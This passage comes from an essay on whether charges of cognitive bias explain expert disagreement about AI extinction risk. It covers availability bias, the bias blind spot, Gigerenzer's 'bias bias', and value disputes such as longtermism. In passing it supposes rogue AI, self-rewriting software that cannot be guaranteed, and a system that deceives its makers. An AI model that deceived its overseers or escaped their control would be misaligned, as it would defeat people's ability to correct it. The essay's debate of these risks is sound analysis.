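A charge of bias is worth taking seriously if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does research show that the tendency pushes people's judgement in the alleged direction?
2. Is there evidence that these particular people show it?
3. Does their position lose support once they correct for it?

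Ord charges that people discount an AI catastrophe because they have no memory of one. Research gives this some support, since people on flood plains tend to prepare for the floods they remember, but no experiment has shown that the same tendency lowers estimates of AI catastrophe. The charge also fits some skeptics better than others. A voter who says that extinction will never happen because it never has is openly showing the bias. Marcus gives a different reason. He writes that he has never seen anyone explain with sophistication how motive and superintelligence would combine to annihilate humanity, and no memory could supply that explanation. Correcting for availability bias would therefore remove the voter's reason but not his. Marcus may still be wrong, but anyone who thinks so has to answer his objection.

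Hamiel's charge about science fiction also has little support. Picturing an event can make it seem more likely, but nobody has established that films raise people's estimates of the risk of human extinction. Nor has anyone measured whether catastrophe-focused advocates see more science fiction than other people, or whether their estimates depend on it. Researchers could test whether thinking about science fiction films affects estimates by prompting a random half of a group of AI specialists to do so, then asking the whole group to estimate the risk.

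If films had made Hubinger's 10% estimate ten times too high, the corrected chance would be 1%, which is still an expected loss of 80 million lives and a strong reason to do more to prevent a catastrophe. If the estimate were 100,000 times too high, the chance would be one in a million and the expected loss 8,000 lives. Measured by expected deaths, the case for putting extinction first would be much weaker. Critics therefore need to show the size of a distortion as well as its direction, and no study has measured that size for any of the four tendencies in the advocates they accuse.

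The third question is meant to prevent the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained their results, and the dream was no reason to doubt it. Similarly, a researcher may have become interested in rogue AI because of a film and then found good arguments that it is dangerous.

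A belief's origin does matter when people accept it on someone's word. If the only reason to believe in a 10% chance of extinction is that Hubinger says so, then how he arrived at the number is relevant. A well-supported charge of bias can justify giving an expert's estimate less weight, but it cannot show that the danger is absent. Much of the public debate in September 2026 was about estimates of this kind, which is one reason to study how experts form them.

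### Bias in the people who make the charge

People notice bias in others more easily than in themselves. The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross called this the bias blind spot in 2002, after finding that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. One likely reason is that people judge others by what they do, but look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, and find no sign of it there. In 2012 Richard West and colleagues found that the blind spot was no smaller in people who did better on tests of cognitive ability. A critic's certainty that films have never influenced her view of AI is therefore weak evidence that they haven't.

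Researchers can also find bias where none exists. Gerd Gigerenzer, who studied road deaths after the September 11 attacks, calls this the "bias bias". In one of his examples, many people expect a tossed coin to produce heads-heads-tails more often than heads-heads-heads. Psychologists have called this an error because each sequence has a 1 in 8 chance in three tosses. But in four tosses, 4 of the 16 possible results contain heads-heads-tails and only 3 contain heads-heads-heads. People who are thinking of longer sequences are therefore right, and the psychologists have applied the wrong standard.

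Someone who treats expected loss as the only sensible standard could make the same mistake about AI by calling prioritarian values a bias. But Gigerenzer's complaint does not apply to every finding. For example, people who would pay almost the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 would struggle to name a standard that their answers meet.

Knowing about biases can make a person's judgement worse. Yudkowsky describes experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking arguments they disagreed with, and those who knew most about politics were especially prone to this because they had more material for counterarguments. Yudkowsky warns that a reader who learns about a new bias may only gain another way to dismiss opponents, and he calls research on biases "dangerous knowledge" when people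 apply it selectively. He advises refuting factual errors first, and argues that if there are none, the psychology doesn't matter.

He follows his own advice to some extent. His warnings about fiction and overly detailed scenarios count against many predictions of an AI disaster. He also admits that he once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, which he says now seems to him "like complete gibberish". But he also lists many psychological reasons why people might not be working to prevent extinction. A reader who already fears AI could easily remember that list and forget the warnings.

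### Disagreement that would remain without bias

Even if everyone corrected for all four tendencies, they would still read the evidence about AI differently. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from different guests and found 7,526 pairs with incompatible conclusions. They looked for root disagreements, meaning those that did not result from another disagreement in the same pair. On average, 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about what will happen, 19% about current or past facts, 11% about values and 4% about definitions.

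One pair was the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so developers can add safeguards at each stage, and thinks well-behaved systems could defeat rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final, and that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of software that can rewrite itself. Two careful people could disagree about this without making any error that psychologists have described, because no one has yet had to control the kind of system Yampolskiy fears.

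The guests were mostly discussing whether a catastrophe will happen. Values would probably matter more if they had been arguing about how to spend money. LeCun and Yampolskiy can agree that extinction would be terrible without agreeing on how much present suffering is worth tolerating to make it less likely. Speakers also often leave their values unstated. The models had to infer about 43% of value judgements in the whole collection, compared with 5% of forecasts.

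The essay *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn’t* reviews policies, internet searches and funding for signs that discussion of extinction has reduced attention to present harms, and finds some reason to think it has not. It concludes that the question matters little because agreement about the size of the risks would end the dispute. But people who agree about the risks could still disagree about priorities. Suppose one programme is certain to save 10,000 lives and another, at the same price, would cut the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. The second saves an expected 80,000 lives but will almost certainly make no difference. One person might choose it because the expected number is larger, while another might think it wrong to let 10,000 identifiable people die for so small a change in risk.

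They would also disagree about how much weight to give future people. AlgorithmWatch describes longtermism as the idea that decisions should depend mainly on their effects on the far future, so that reducing the chance of extinction counts for more than an improvement such as building a hospital. Someone who accepts this could favour the second programme even if it cut the chance of extinction by only one in a trillion, but someone who believes that governments owe most to people alive today would reject it.

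People can also agree about both risks and values but disagree about what would help. Noema's essay argues that researchers can reduce existential risk at many points by solving pressing problems that already exist, without making extinction a global priority. Someone who believes this can take catastrophe as seriously as Ord does and still begin with present harms. Ord's supporters may doubt that work on biased hiring software would teach anyone how to control a system that deceives its makers, and no study has measured how much it would.
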